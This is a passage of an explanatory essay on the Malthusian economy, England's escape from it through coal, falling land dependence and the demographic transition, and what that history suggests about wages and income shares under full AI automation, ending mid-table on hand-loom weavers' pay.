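# What the escape from the Malthusian economy suggests about growth without human labor

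## What was the Malthusian economy?

In a Malthusian economy, land is limited, so better technology mostly leads to a larger population rather than higher incomes. Many economists think most societies before the Industrial Revolution were roughly like this. The name comes from Thomas Robert Malthus, who published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798, when the pattern was already breaking down in his native England. Galor (2010) reports in *Unified Growth Theory and Comparative Development* that income per person has since risen about tenfold worldwide. Most people shared in that rise through their pay, because machines and new methods made an hour of work worth more. AI that can do human work might bring another jump in growth but make work less valuable. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, concluded that full automation, in which machines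 can do every task that people now do for pay, would raise growth dramatically and shrink workers' share of income, while wages could rise or fall. Understanding what limited growth in the Malthusian economy helps explain why escaping one limit might favor labor and escaping another might not.

### Land, labor and births

The simplest version of the model has two inputs, land and labor. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, write it as

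Y = A·Z^α·L^(1−α)

where Y is output, Z is land, L is the number of workers and A is technology, meaning how much a given amount of land and labor yields. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much output depends on land: one percent more land raises output by α percent. Doubling land and labor together doubles output. Doubling labor alone raises it by less, because the extra workers have to farm poorer ground and work the good ground harder.

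The wage follows from the marginal product of labor, which is the extra output from one more worker. In a competitive market employers keep hiring until the last worker adds just as much as he costs. Differentiating the formula with respect to L gives

W = (1−α)·A·(Z/L)^α

so pay goes up with technology and with land per worker, and goes down as the population grows. Medieval labor markets were often not competitive, since many peasants owed their lords unpaid work. Bouscasse and colleagues use the pay of unskilled building workers partly for this reason, as those workers were relatively free to come and go.

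The other half of the model is about births and deaths. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany between 1730 and 1870, sets out the equations that most researchers use. In slightly simplified notation, with w for the logarithm of the real wage, they are

birth rate = b₀ + g·w

death rate = d₀ − h·w

Better pay lets couples marry earlier and raise more children, and it also keeps more people alive. Malthus's name for the restraint that low pay puts on births was the preventive check. He called the deaths that come with poverty the positive check. Population stops changing when births equal deaths, and solving for the wage at that point gives

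w* = (d₀ − b₀)/(g + h)

Technology and land do not appear in this expression. They determine how many people live at the resting wage, but not the wage itself. Hygiene, marriage customs, contraception and violence do affect the wage, sometimes perversely. For example, a permanently higher death rate raises the wage of the survivors.

Economists usually call the resting level the subsistence wage, the pay that just covers what a worker needs to live. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Explaining the flat part of the hockey stick* defines it only as the living standard below which a population shrinks. Where people marry late, that standard can be some way above hunger.

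### A worked example

Suppose α = 1/2, so the exponents mean taking square roots, and there are 100 acres, 100 workers and technology equal to 1. Output is 100 units. A 101st worker would add about half a unit, so the wage is 0.5. Workers receive 50 units and landowners receive the other 50 as rent.

| Situation | Technology | Land | Workers | Output | Wage | Total rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
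| Start | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 |
| Technology doubles | 2 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Population has adjusted | 2 | 100 | 400 | 400 | 0.50 | 200 |
| Plague halves the original population | 1 | 100 | 50 | 71 | 0.71 | 35 |
| Conquest doubles the original land | 1 | 200 | 100 | 141 | 0.71 | 71 |
| Population has adjusted to the conquest | 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0.50 | 100 |

When technology doubles, the wage doubles at once. Births then exceed deaths, and each additional worker lowers the wage. It returns to 0.5 only when the population has quadrupled, which halves the square root of land per worker. By then, output and rent have also quadrupled on the same 100 acres, so the lasting gain per head goes to the landowners.

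Doubling technology multiplies the population by 2^(1/α). Bouscasse and colleagues estimate α at about 0.7 from how English wages and population changed across the Black Death, the plague that reached England in 1348. At that value, doubling technology supports about 2.7 times as many people.

A plague that halves the population cuts output by 29 percent but raises the wage by 41 percent. The wage then falls back as the population recovers, as it did in England over the two and a half centuries after the Black Death. Conquest that doubles the land also raises the wage by 41 percent, but the gain disappears by the time the population has doubled.

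The example is also close to one common reading of the very long run. In *Ensorcelled by þe Devil of Malthus*, DeLong puts world population at about 15 million in 3000 BCE and 480 million in 1500 CE, a 32-fold rise. He thinks technology improved perhaps sixfold over that period, while typical living standards stayed near $2.50 a day. With α = 1/2, a sixfold improvement should support 36 times as many people. This match is a weak test, since nobody can measure the technology of 3000 BCE directly and estimates like DeLong's rely on the same arithmetic. His independent evidence for low living standards is that adults in farming societies were around four inches shorter than people are now, and that population grew about 2 percent per generation, when a well-fed preindustrial population could roughly double in that time.

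### Inputs that grow and inputs that do not

Land in this model is a fixed factor, meaning that investment cannot increase it. A valley with 100 acres still has 100 acres after its people have saved for a decade. An accumulable factor is one that people can increase by investing output. A workshop that spends 10 of its 100 units of output on looms costing one unit each has ten more looms the following year. Workers in a Malthusian economy are like looms in that extra output leads to more of them, but each worker has to be fed from the output he adds.

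The labor share is the part of national income paid to people for their work. In the example it is one half both at the start (50 out of 100) and at the end (200 out of 400). It stays at 1−α whatever happens to technology, land or population because of an assumption built into the formula about how easily land can replace labor.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose an economy doubles its machines per worker. If the elasticity is 2, the income of machine owners rises by 41 percent relative to the income of workers. If it is 1, as in the formula above, the split does not change, and if it is 0.5, machine owners' relative income falls by half. Accumulating an input therefore raises its share of income when the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it when the elasticity is below 1, since in the second case the plentiful input is of little use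 without more of the scarce one. The economists Jones and Tonetti describe tasks with an elasticity well below 1 as "weak links", because output depends on the slowest-improving task even after machines have taken over most of the others.

Bouscasse and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution between land and labor of 0.66. At that value, a plague that doubled land per worker would cut landowners' income by about 30 percent relative to workers' income. The simple formula therefore probably understates how much survivors gained at landowners' expense. The long-run conclusion still holds because it depends only on land being fixed and on population growing when people are better off.

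### A test across countries

If the model is right, then at any date before industrialization the places with better land or better technology should have been more crowded, and no richer. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 CE, using territories with modern national borders as their units. (They write technology as multiplying land, so in their version doubling it doubles the population. The choice affects only the scale on which one measures technology.)

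Causation between technology and population can run both ways, because a large population may produce more inventions. Ashraf and Galor therefore needed a source of technological difference that population had not caused. They used the number of years since a territory's people took up farming, since early farmers had a head start in writing, metalworking and transport. As a further check, they predicted the date of farming from the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication that were native to each region in prehistory, which medieval population can hardly have influenced. They measured land quality by the share of arable land and the suitability of soil and climate, and adjusted for latitude, access to water and continent.

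Across 147 countries in 1500, a one percent longer farming history was associated with 1.09 percent higher population density, and one percent more productive land with 0.58 percent higher density. A check using data on wild species, available for 96 countries, found a larger effect for farming history, 2.08 percent. Income figures exist for far fewer places, so Ashraf and Galor compared density and income in the same small group of countries. The table shows the percentage change associated with a one percent increase in each cause.

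| Year | Countries | Longer farming history: density | Longer farming history: income | Better land: density | Better land: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 29 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 1000 CE | 26 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| 1500 CE | 31 | 1.34 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

All the density effects are statistically significant, and none of the income effects are. But the same pattern would appear if people had moved toward productive places until pay evened out, in which case an invention in one region would raise incomes a little everywhere. Ashraf and Galor looked for this by comparing changes in technology with later changes in density and income. Territories whose technology advanced more between 1000 BCE and 1 CE had faster growth in density over the next thousand years, but income was not linked to technology and had no general upward trend.

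With only 31 countries, these estimates have a wide margin of error. The 1500 data cannot rule out an effect of farming history on income as large as 0.4. That would not be negligible, though it would still be well below the effect on density.

The population figures are a more serious problem. Ashraf and Galor took them from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, argued that for most countries before 1500 the atlas contains little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones often started from the kind of economy they believed a place had and estimated how many people it could support, so using their figures to test whether productive economies had more people is partly circular. They also gave many figures only for whole regions, which Ashraf and Galor split into countries by assuming equal density.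 The figures for about three quarters of the African and Western Hemisphere countries in the data come from such splits, so there are fewer independent observations than countries. Guinnane treats the published margins of error as lower bounds.

Guinnane did not rerun this test, and no correct set of figures exists to rerun it with. The results are what a Malthusian would expect, but they are weak evidence if one doubts the atlas. The model has firmer support from England, where records of wages and population are much better.

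### How long is the long run?

Historians have a different complaint, which would stand even if the data were perfect. Bret Devereaux, a historian of ancient Rome who writes the blog ACOUP, makes it in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025). When he argues that ordinary people lived better under Rome than under some other regime, readers reply that this is impossible because population growth would soon have erased any gain. Devereaux agrees that this follows from Malthus's premises given unlimited time, but he objects that societies did not have unlimited time.

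Farming peoples were still spreading into new land when industrialization began, and world population, as far as anyone can tell, never leveled off. Within a single region, a new crop rotation, wider trade, more mills and draft animals, or a less greedy ruling class could create what Devereaux calls "headroom" between what people produced and what they needed. Preindustrial populations grew slowly, so using up the headroom might take centuries, and before then an invasion, an epidemic or another invention would usually change the conditions again. States and economic systems also last for centuries, so a gain that takes that long to fade is real for the people living through it.

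The model's defenders can accept most of this, because the equations allow golden ages when population responds slowly to income. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that in England a doubling of real income raised population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. They also estimate that the population took between 116 and 354 years to recover half of its losses after a plague, depending on how days worked are counted.

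Steady technological progress can keep the wage above w* indefinitely. For the wage to stay level while technology improves at a rate μ, population has to grow at μ/α, and it will grow that fast only if the log of the wage exceeds the log of w* by μ/(α(g + h)). With the English estimates, productivity growth of 3 percent a decade would eventually double the wage, and 6 percent would quadruple it. When progress stops, the wage falls back to w* over several centuries.

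The same formula is consistent with Devereaux's observation that world population never stopped rising. Slow invention would keep raising the ceiling on population, and population would follow close behind. If invention proceeds at the pace DeLong assumes, about 4 percent a century, the formula puts the wage only about a tenth above its level in a world without invention. The gap is nearer a quarter if population responded as weakly as the lower English estimate implies. Both figures are rough because they apply an English estimate to the whole world, but they suggest why a typical farmer in 1500 CE could be little better off than one in 3000 BCE even though population kept rising.

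Defended this way, the model permits several centuries of doubled wages, so it cannot show that Roman institutions made no difference to Roman living standards. Devereaux's readers were using it to argue exactly that. It supports the narrower claim that gains in pay lasted only as long as something kept producing them.

The defenders have a weaker answer to Devereaux's other argument, about comforts that do not affect survival. A larger population on the same land can include more people who do not farm, and some of them will make things that ordinary households buy. Late medieval peasants seem to have owned more metal tools than Roman ones, and Roman towns had aqueducts and cheap, good pottery. Two societies can eat the same 3,000 calories a day and live quite differently, but they look the same in a model with a single good. DeLong's measurements of height do not settle the matter either,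 because height depends on food and disease, and a farmer with a tiled roof and clean water could be as short as one who had neither.

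## How did output escape the limits of land and population?

England has wage and population records going back to the thirteenth century, so economists can date the end of the Malthusian pattern more closely there than anywhere else. Bouscasse and colleagues used those records to estimate that English productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600, then grew by about 2 percent a decade until 1800 and about 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

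Even 5 percent a decade is only half a percent a year, which seems too little on its own to end the Malthusian economy, which had lasted since the invention of farming. Its effect was larger because production came to depend much less on land, mostly in the century after 1760, and because English parents began to have fewer children from the 1870s. The best-known theories of these two changes each leave out most of what the other explains.

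### Reading productivity from wages

Economists normally measure productivity by comparing output with the inputs that went into it. Nobody has good figures for either in medieval England, so Bouscasse and colleagues worked from wages and population instead. In logarithms, the wage formula of the Malthusian model is

w = constant + a − α·l

where w, a and l stand for the real wage, productivity and the number of workers, and α is the exponent on land. On a graph with population along the bottom and wages up the side, this is a downward-sloping line, the labor demand curve. A change in population moves the country along the line, while a change in productivity shifts the whole line.

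They set the slope of the line at 0.7, their estimate from the Black Death, which killed people for reasons that had little to do with wages. The estimate is the rise in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s divided by the fall in population. They skipped the 1350s because the Statute of Laborers of 1351 capped wages at their level before the plague. With this slope, they could work out how much population alone would have changed wages in each decade and attribute the rest of the change to productivity. Suppose that the population doubles and the wage does not change. If productivity had stayed the same, the wage would have fallen by 38 percent, so productivity must have risen by 62 percent to hold it level.

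The finding of no productivity growth before 1600 barely depends on how steeply wages fall as population grows. Plagues had halved the English population by 1450, but by the 1630s population and wages were both back to almost exactly their levels in 1300. If productivity had grown, the same number of people on the same land would have earned more. During the seventeenth century, population and wages began to rise together for the first time in these records.

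Growth most likely began in 1600, but the date is uncertain. In the simplest version of the estimate, there is a 60 percent probability that it began before 1640 and a 73 percent probability that it began before 1680. That leaves about one chance in four that the timing fits a well-known argument that growth started with the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament gained lasting power over the Crown and property became more secure. Bouscasse and colleagues prefer causes closer to 1600, such as printing and the spread of literacy, the sale of monastery land after the Reformation, and overseas trade. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, probably because of trade. The researchers' method cannot distinguish between these causes.

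The economic historian Gregory Clark had earlier averaged wages, rents and returns on capital and concluded that English productivity was no higher in the middle of the nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 96 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500. They trace part of the disagreement to an error in Clark's 2010 series, which lowered productivity by more than a fifth between 1540 and 1550 and which Clark later corrected. The rest comes mainly from how each side weighs land, labor and capital. Another economic historian, Robert Allen, estimated that productivity in farming alone rose by 162 percent between 1500 and 1850, which leaves Clark's estimate as the outlier.

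A more general worry is that the method treats the wage as equal to the marginal product of labor. Underpayment by a constant fraction would not affect measured growth, but if employers' power over workers weakened over time, the method would record the resulting rise in wages as productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues think this bias is small because such changes were slow, but growth of 2 percent a decade is slow too, so that reply is not quite enough. By a rough calculation, though, weakening employer power could explain all of the measured growth between 1600 and 1800 only if employers paid about 60 percent of the marginal product in 1600 and all of it in 1800. That would be a large change for hired builders, who were already fairly free to leave.

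English people seem to have worked many more days a year by 1800 than in the fifteenth century, and allowing for this raises estimated productivity growth to 3 percent a decade before 1800 and 6 percent after 1810. Productivity here covers more than invention, since better institutions, foreign trade and the exploitation of colonies would all raise it.

### Why slow growth was enough to raise pay

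Growth this slow could raise wages because better pay increased English population growth only slightly. One earlier team estimated that the population took 107 years to recover half its losses after a plague, and another estimated 431 years. Bouscasse and colleagues' two estimates fall between these. If people worked the same number of days throughout, the data cannot rule out that population growth did not respond to pay at all. When days worked are allowed to vary, the response is clearly positive but still small.

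Even a weak response of population to income can add up. The English population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. Wages had not risen enough to explain this, but households also earned more by working more days, and Bouscasse and colleagues can reproduce most of the increase once they include the extra days. Population growth held wages back in the late eighteenth century. But by the 1860s wages were well above their old level, even with three times as many people on the same land, because an extra worker no longer lowered the wage as much as before.

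### Coal and the declining importance of land

To measure this, Bouscasse and colleagues added capital to the formula, so that output is

Y = A·Z^α·K^β·L^(1−α−β)

where K is capital, such as buildings and machines, and Z, L and A are land, workers and technology as before. They then let the exponents change after 1760 and used land rents to work out how. If farmland had stayed as important as ever, a rapid increase in workers and machines would have made each acre far more valuable, and rents would have soared. In fact rents rose only modestly.

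From this they infer that the exponent on land fell from 0.54 in 1760 to 0.29 in 1860, while labor's rose from 0.23 to 0.36 and capital's from 0.23 to 0.35. Before 1760, doubling the population would have cut the wage by about 38 percent once investors had adjusted the stock of capital. By 1860, it would have cut the wage by about 27 percent.

Accounting for land's declining importance also lowers estimates of productivity growth during the Industrial Revolution. When Bouscasse and colleagues held the exponents constant, they estimated that productivity grew by 16 percent a decade after 1800. When they let land's exponent fall, the estimate dropped to 5 percent. They note that the difference is partly one of definition, since a simpler model would count land's declining importance as productivity growth.

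The main cause was coal. Before steam power, nearly all energy came from land, as fodder for horses and oxen, food for workers, and wood for fires. The table shows energy use in England and Wales in petajoules, based on figures compiled by the historian E. A. Wrigley.

| Source | 1560 | 1700 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work animals and people | 36 | 60 | 76 | 118 |
| Firewood | 22 | 23 | 19 | 2 |
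| Wind and water | 1 | 2 | 14 | 26 |
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 409 | 1,689 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 517 | 1,835 |
| Coal's part of the total | 11% | 50% | 79% | 92% |

Without coal, England and Wales would have had less energy in 1850 than they used in 1700, despite having a much larger population. A coal mine takes up little land. While people burned coal only for heat, it could replace firewood but not horses. The steam engine turned heat into motion, so coal could also do work that had required muscles.

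The table also suggests that the escape from land may have begun earlier and more gradually than Bouscasse and colleagues estimate. Coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, but they hold land's importance fixed until 1760, when their figures for capital begin. Some of what they count as productivity growth in the seventeenth century may therefore have been coal replacing woodland.

Europe also relied on land in the New World, which sent it grain and took in its emigrants. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) draws on the historian Kenneth Pomeranz's idea of this land as "ghost acres." Imported grain would hold down English rents just as steam engines did, and the two effects cannot be separated in the rent figures. Importing food lets a country escape the limits of its own land, but not the world as a whole.

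### A technology that needs no land

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, offer the simplest account of how an economy might leave land behind. Their title refers to Robert Solow, whose model of modern growth has labor and capital but no land. In their version people can make the same good in two ways, which they compare to a family farm and a factory:

farm output = M·K^0.1·L^0.6·Z^0.3

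factory output = S·K^0.4·L^0.6

M and S are the levels of farm and factory technology, and both improve at steady rates.

At the start, S is so low that nobody builds factories. The economy is Malthusian, and wages and the return on capital stay constant.

Meanwhile people keep learning things that would be useful in a factory if anyone had one. Anyone thinking of building one would have to pay the going wage w and the going rental price of capital r. The cheapest way to make one unit would cost

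(1/S)·(r/0.4)^0.4·(w/0.6)^0.6

and if the good sells for 1, the factory is worth building only when this cost is below 1. Because w and r stay level, the cost falls as S rises, and sooner or later it drops below 1. Workers and capital then start to move into factories.

Workers and capital keep moving from farms to factories because land does not limit factory output. Doubling both on a fixed amount of land raises farm output by only 62 percent, while doubling both in factories doubles output. Once this shift begins, technical progress raises income per person even while the population grows. A few farms always survive because it is profitable to work land with very little labor, but their share of the economy shrinks toward zero.

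In the model, the Industrial Revolution happens when production that doesn't need land becomes profitable. No invention, war or change of government triggers it, and preferences, policies and rates of technical progress stay the same. The model can therefore explain why technical progress left living standards unchanged for centuries and then, at similar rates, raised them greatly. It also fits some broad facts. Hansen and Prescott cite figures in which British output per hour was almost the same in 1780 as in 1700, and 22 times higher by 1989. American farmland was worth 88 percent of a year's national output in 1870 and 9 percent in 1990, and Hansen and Prescott think the 1990 figure would have been below 5 percent without farm subsidies.

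The model's weak point is its assumption about how fast factory technology improves before anyone uses it. Hansen and Prescott set factory knowledge, S, to rise by 52 percent in each 35-year generation because that gives modern growth of about 2 percent a year. They set farm knowledge, M, to rise by 3.2 percent. S therefore improves about thirteen times as fast as M, even in the centuries before there are any factories. If S had to triple before the first factory became profitable, that would take about 90 years at their rate, but more than 1,200 if S improved only as fast as M. The transition is inevitable in the model as long as S grows at all, but its timing depends on a growth rate chosen to match the twentieth century. In practice people learned to build better engines largely by building engines, which the model leaves out.

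Hansen and Prescott also assume a pattern of population growth. In their model, population growth rises with living standards until the population doubles every generation, then falls back to zero. They took this pattern from historical data and write that their theory is "silent as to why this occurs." Peak population growth in the model is also faster than in England, where the population took about 70 years to double between 1740 and 1860.

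England's move away from land was slower too. In the simulation, less than 1 percent of labor and capital remains on farms three generations after the first factory. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that land's exponent was still 0.29 a century after 1760, a little over half of its old value. Perhaps real factory technology improved more slowly than the model's, or people's need for food, which factories cannot make, kept farms going. In Hansen and Prescott's model, farms and factories make the same good, so nobody has to grow food.

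The model assumes that labor's exponent is 0.6 in both formulas because there were no good data on how farm income was divided in earlier centuries. The 30 percent of income that went to landowners therefore goes to owners of capital, and labor's share cannot change. The model is useful for understanding how output stopped depending on land, but it cannot show whether workers gained more than others from the change.

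### Fewer children and more schooling

At first, most of Europe's output growth supported a larger population. Galor and Weil report that output in Western Europe grew by 0.3 percent a year between 1500 and 1700 and by 0.6 percent between 1700 and 1820, and that population grew about two thirds as fast in both periods. Population growth was 40 percent as large as output growth between 1820 and 1870, and 20 percent as large between 1929 and 1990.

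Output escaped these limits because of the demographic transition, the fall in death rates and then birth rates that came with industrialization. In England, births dropped from 154 a year per thousand women aged 15 to 44 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Malthus would have expected births to rise, since people were better off than ever. Average schooling in England and Wales also rose, from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 5.2 for those born in 1852–56 and 9.1 for those born around 1900.

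Galor and Weil connect the two trends. In their model, parents divide their time between earning and raising children, and care about their own consumption and how much their children will be able to earn. Every child takes some time, and an educated child takes more. Education is more worth the time when technology is changing quickly, because what parents know goes out of date and schooling helps people cope with new methods. When methods stay the same for generations, children can learn them by watching their parents.

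The number of children a parent has is the time the parent can spare for them divided by the time each child takes. In an example with made-up numbers, parents want to give 30 percent of their time to children but must first earn enough to survive. A child without schooling takes 15 percent of a parent's time. Each child in the model has one parent, so one child per parent keeps the population constant.

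| Stage | Income, relative to bare survival | Time for children | Time per child | Children per parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, no schooling | 1.18 | 15% | 15% | 1.00 |
| Faster progress, a little schooling | 1.33 | 25% | 20% | 1.25 |
| Rapid progress, a lot of schooling | 3.00 | 30% | 30% | 1.00 |
| Same income, no schooling | 3.00 | 30% | 15% | 2.00 |

In the first row the economy is Malthusian. When progress speeds up, parents become better off and have more time for children. This extra time is more than a little schooling requires, so the population grows. Income per person grows too, but more slowly than output. Once parents need little of the day to earn enough to survive, further income does not lead them to give more time to children. But schooling keeps getting more valuable, so parents spend more time on each child and have fewer children. The last row shows that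 higher income alone would not have reduced births, since without schooling this population would double every generation.

Earlier economists had struggled to explain how an economy could leave the Malthusian state. Le Fur (2025), in *Inside the black box of population growth*, describes models from the 1950s, including a short passage in Solow's own paper, in which a poor economy is trapped and needs a large push, such as a burst of investment, to jump to a growth path. Galor (2024), in *Unified Growth Theory*, objects that productivity rose gradually during the Industrial Revolution, so there was no sudden push.

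Galor and Weil explain the escape with a model in which the Malthusian trap eventually disappears. They assume that technology improves a little faster when the population is larger. During the Malthusian centuries, technical progress adds people instead of raising incomes, but the larger population slowly speeds up progress. For a long time progress is still too slow to affect schooling. Eventually it is fast enough to make some schooling worthwhile, and educated workers then speed it up further, which makes schooling more valuable again. At that point the economy no longer has an income level at which it would settle back into stagnation.

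Galor and Weil's theory explains why population growth rose during industrialization and then fell, a pattern Hansen and Prescott take as given. It explains much less about land. The model has no capital, land's exponent never changes, and nobody owns the land, so workers receive all of the output. Galor and Weil made these choices to keep the mathematics manageable and argue that they do not affect the main result. Their economy has nothing that corresponds to coal, and people escape land's limit only because technology, which multiplies the land, grows faster than the population.

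Galor and Weil's second, more important assumption is that the speed of technical change makes schooling valuable, not how advanced technology is. They rejected the alternative, that more advanced technology always needs more education, because it would mean technical change had favored skilled workers throughout history, and parts of the Industrial Revolution favored unskilled ones. Some evidence for their choice comes from India, where new crop varieties arrived quickly during the Green Revolution of the 1960s and 1970s. The economists Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig found that schooling became more valuable there and that more children went to school.

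### Did parents trade numbers for schooling?

The timing of England's fall in births is awkward for the theory. *Malthus to modernity* (Clark and Cummins, 2015) dates modern growth to about 1780, a century before English couples as a whole seem to have begun limiting births. If growth began in 1600, the gap is closer to three centuries. Galor and Weil's model allows for a delay, because births should rise in its middle stage before they fall, and in England they did not peak until 1871. But the model does not predict how long that stage should last, so a gap of any length would be hard to count as evidence against it. More encouraging for the theory, Clark and Cummins also found that middle- and upper-class families had begun to have fewer children at about the time of the Industrial Revolution, a change hidden in the national averages.

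A more direct test is whether children in large families received less education. Before contraception, family size depended largely on luck, so comparing large and small families is something like an experiment. In *The Child Quality-Quantity Tradeoff, England, 1780-1880*, Clark and Cummins found that family size had only minor effects on children's schooling and occupations. Having more children did divide up the fortunes of rich families, they found, but even this effect had largely faded by the grandchildren's generation. They concluded that growth theory would have to find another explanation for growth.

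Marc Klemp and Jacob Weisdorf reached the opposite conclusion from English family histories of the sixteenth to nineteenth centuries, summarized in the University of Copenhagen's *Fecundity, Fertility, and the Formation of Human Capital*. Children of couples who conceived less easily had fewer siblings and were more likely to learn to read and to enter skilled, well-paid work. Galor adds evidence from French settlers in Quebec between 1608 and 1800. Founders with moderately large families had more descendants after four generations than those with the largest families, apparently because their children were more likely to survive, marry and become literate.

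Klemp and Weisdorf's finding suggests that a trade-off existed, but for the theory to hold, it must also have been large enough, and grown enough with technical change, to reduce births across a whole country. The small effects Clark and Cummins found make that doubtful for England before 1880. Schooling could also have spread for reasons that had little to do with parents' choices, such as governments deciding to provide it. Galor and Weil accept that public education would change how their model behaves.

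The size of England's population also cannot explain when productivity began to grow. England had about as many people in the 1630s as in 1300, and wages were the same, but productivity started to grow only around the later date. A defender of the theory could plausibly reply that ideas came from all over Europe and accumulated over time, but this makes the link between population and progress harder to test. In Foreman-Peck and Zhou's (2020) model, England's escape began instead with the population losses that followed the Black Death, and families' investment in their children eventually raised wages even as the population grew. This would put the cause some two centuries before Bouscasse and colleagues find any growth in productivity, so its effects would have had to build up for a long time without showing in wages.

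England may not have needed the fall in births to escape. Bouscasse and colleagues calculated how high wages would have risen if population had kept responding to income as it did in 1860. Productivity growth of 6 percent a decade would eventually have raised wages 19-fold if land mattered as much to production as it did in 1860, but only fourfold if it mattered as much as it did before the Industrial Revolution. They estimate that in 1860 wages were already heading toward a level more than five times what people earned. Wages would have taken many generations to reach that level, and the fall in births sped up the rise. Even so, the calculation favors the view that the escape came mostly from the declining importance of land.

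### Three kinds of decoupling

"Decoupling" can mean several things here, and they did not all happen.

Output became less dependent on land. In 1560 a country that wanted more heat, transport or cloth needed more acres for wood, fodder and wool. By 1850 it could mostly use coal and machines instead. Land still mattered, since people had to eat and land's exponent was still 0.29 in 1860, but it no longer limited the size of the whole economy.

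A larger population no longer meant lower income per person. Britain's population rose from about 11 million in 1780 to 57 million in 1989, while output per hour grew 22-fold. After the 1870s, higher pay also did not lead to more births.

An hour of work produced far more in 1989 than in 1780, but output still depended on human labor. In Hansen and Prescott's formulas, labor has the same exponent on the farm and in the factory, and neither produces anything without workers. Workers could not be built as machines could, so when parents began to have fewer children, workers became scarcer relative to machines. After a long pause in the early decades of industrialization, their pay rose along with output.

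The labor share of income indicates how much the economy still depended on workers. Hansen and Prescott use 60 percent for modern industrial economies and think Britain's share probably rose a little between 1780 and 1989. Its level in the nineteenth century is less certain. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate an exponent for labor of only 0.36 in 1860, but they warn that these exponents differ from income shares when land and labor are poor substitutes, as was probably the case. Their estimate of labor's exponent also rises during industrialization.

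Full automation would end output's dependence on human labor, which the escape from the Malthusian economy did not do. If a factory in Hansen and Prescott's model doubles its machines without hiring anyone, its output rises by 32 percent, because there are too few workers for the new machines. If machines could also do the workers' tasks, doubling them would raise output by 100 percent.

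## Who lost when land stopped holding growth back?

Landowners had kept most of the lasting gains in the Malthusian economy, so they had the most to lose when production began to need less land. Machines also took over the trade of hand-loom weavers and nearly all the work of horses, and British workers in general may have waited decades for industrial growth to raise their pay. Human workers facing AI have something in common with each of these groups.

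### Landowners

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, puts landowners' share of British national income at about 22 percent in 1770 and 10 percent in 1860. Landowners did not become poorer, because the economy grew so much that a tenth of it in 1860 was worth more than a fifth in 1770. Real rents rose slowly until late in the nineteenth century. According to a history textbook from Macmillan, a few thousand families still owned more than half of Britain's cultivated land in the mid-nineteenth century.

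Land rents fell after the late 1870s, when railways and steamships were bringing cheap American grain to Europe. Wheat dropped from 22 percent of English farm output to 7 percent in under thirty years, and the average rent per acre fell by 29 percent between 1877 and 1901. England had no more land than before, but it no longer depended on that land for its bread. Germany protected its landowners with a grain tariff in 1879. Britain had repealed its own grain tariffs, the Corn Laws, in 1846 and did not bring them back.

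By then landowners were losing control of Parliament. Before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote, and landowners could in effect choose the members for many seats. The 1832 Reform Act gave seats to industrial towns and votes to more of the middle class. The secret ballot, introduced in 1872, stopped landlords from checking how their tenants voted, and an 1884 Act extended the vote to a majority of men. In 1909 the House of Lords, where the great landowners sat by inheritance, rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. The Parliament Act of 1911 ended the Lords' power to block budgets and let them delay most other laws for only about two years. Landowners lost political power more slowly than economic power, since they dominated Parliament for most of a century in which land's share of income was shrinking.

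Most landowners stayed rich. Rothery (2007), in *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935*, looked up what 250 landowners from three counties left when they died. Their personal wealth held up through the farm depression, averaging about £78,000, and Rothery concludes that families had moved money out of land and into safer investments. Laws of 1882 and 1890 helped by letting heirs sell estates that family settlements had tied up. By the usual estimate, which some historians dispute, about 6 million acres changed hands between 1910 and 1921. Most of the gentry estates that came up for sale went to the tenants who farmed them.

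*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) reaches a similar result for hereditary peers. Their average wealth did not fall during the farm depression, and serious decline began only with the Second World War, probably because of postwar politics and taxes. Both studies use probate records, which list what people owned when they died, and both mostly leave out land held in family settlements, so a fall in the value of the family estate would not show up directly. New peerages for rich businessmen also hid some of the decline between the wars. The records are good evidence that landowners had other wealth to live on, but they give little information about how much value the land itself lost.

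Landowners who expected rents to fall could sell their estates to more hopeful buyers and put the proceeds into railway shares. The buyers then carried the risk, and rents fell by another 26 percent between 1921 and 1936. A worker who expects AI to lower wages cannot sell thirty years of future work in advance, and can only save out of wages while they last.

People who already own shares are in a position closer to the landowners'. Some optimists about AI expect humanity as a whole to live this way, on income from the machines it owns. British landowners did live on their investments, but they meanwhile lost control of the government.

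### Hand-loom weavers

Machines at first made hand-loom weavers better off. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson 2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century and 300 by about 1795. Weaving was still done by hand, so it became the bottleneck in making cloth, and thousands of people took it up, including many former spinners. In the best years, between 1780 and 1800, weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

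Then factories began to use power looms. The table shows the number of workers in the British cotton industry and the weekly pay of hand-loom weavers in old pence (twelve to a shilling). The figures come from series that the statistician George Henry Wood compiled in 1910.

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Factory workers | Weavers' weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 | no figure |
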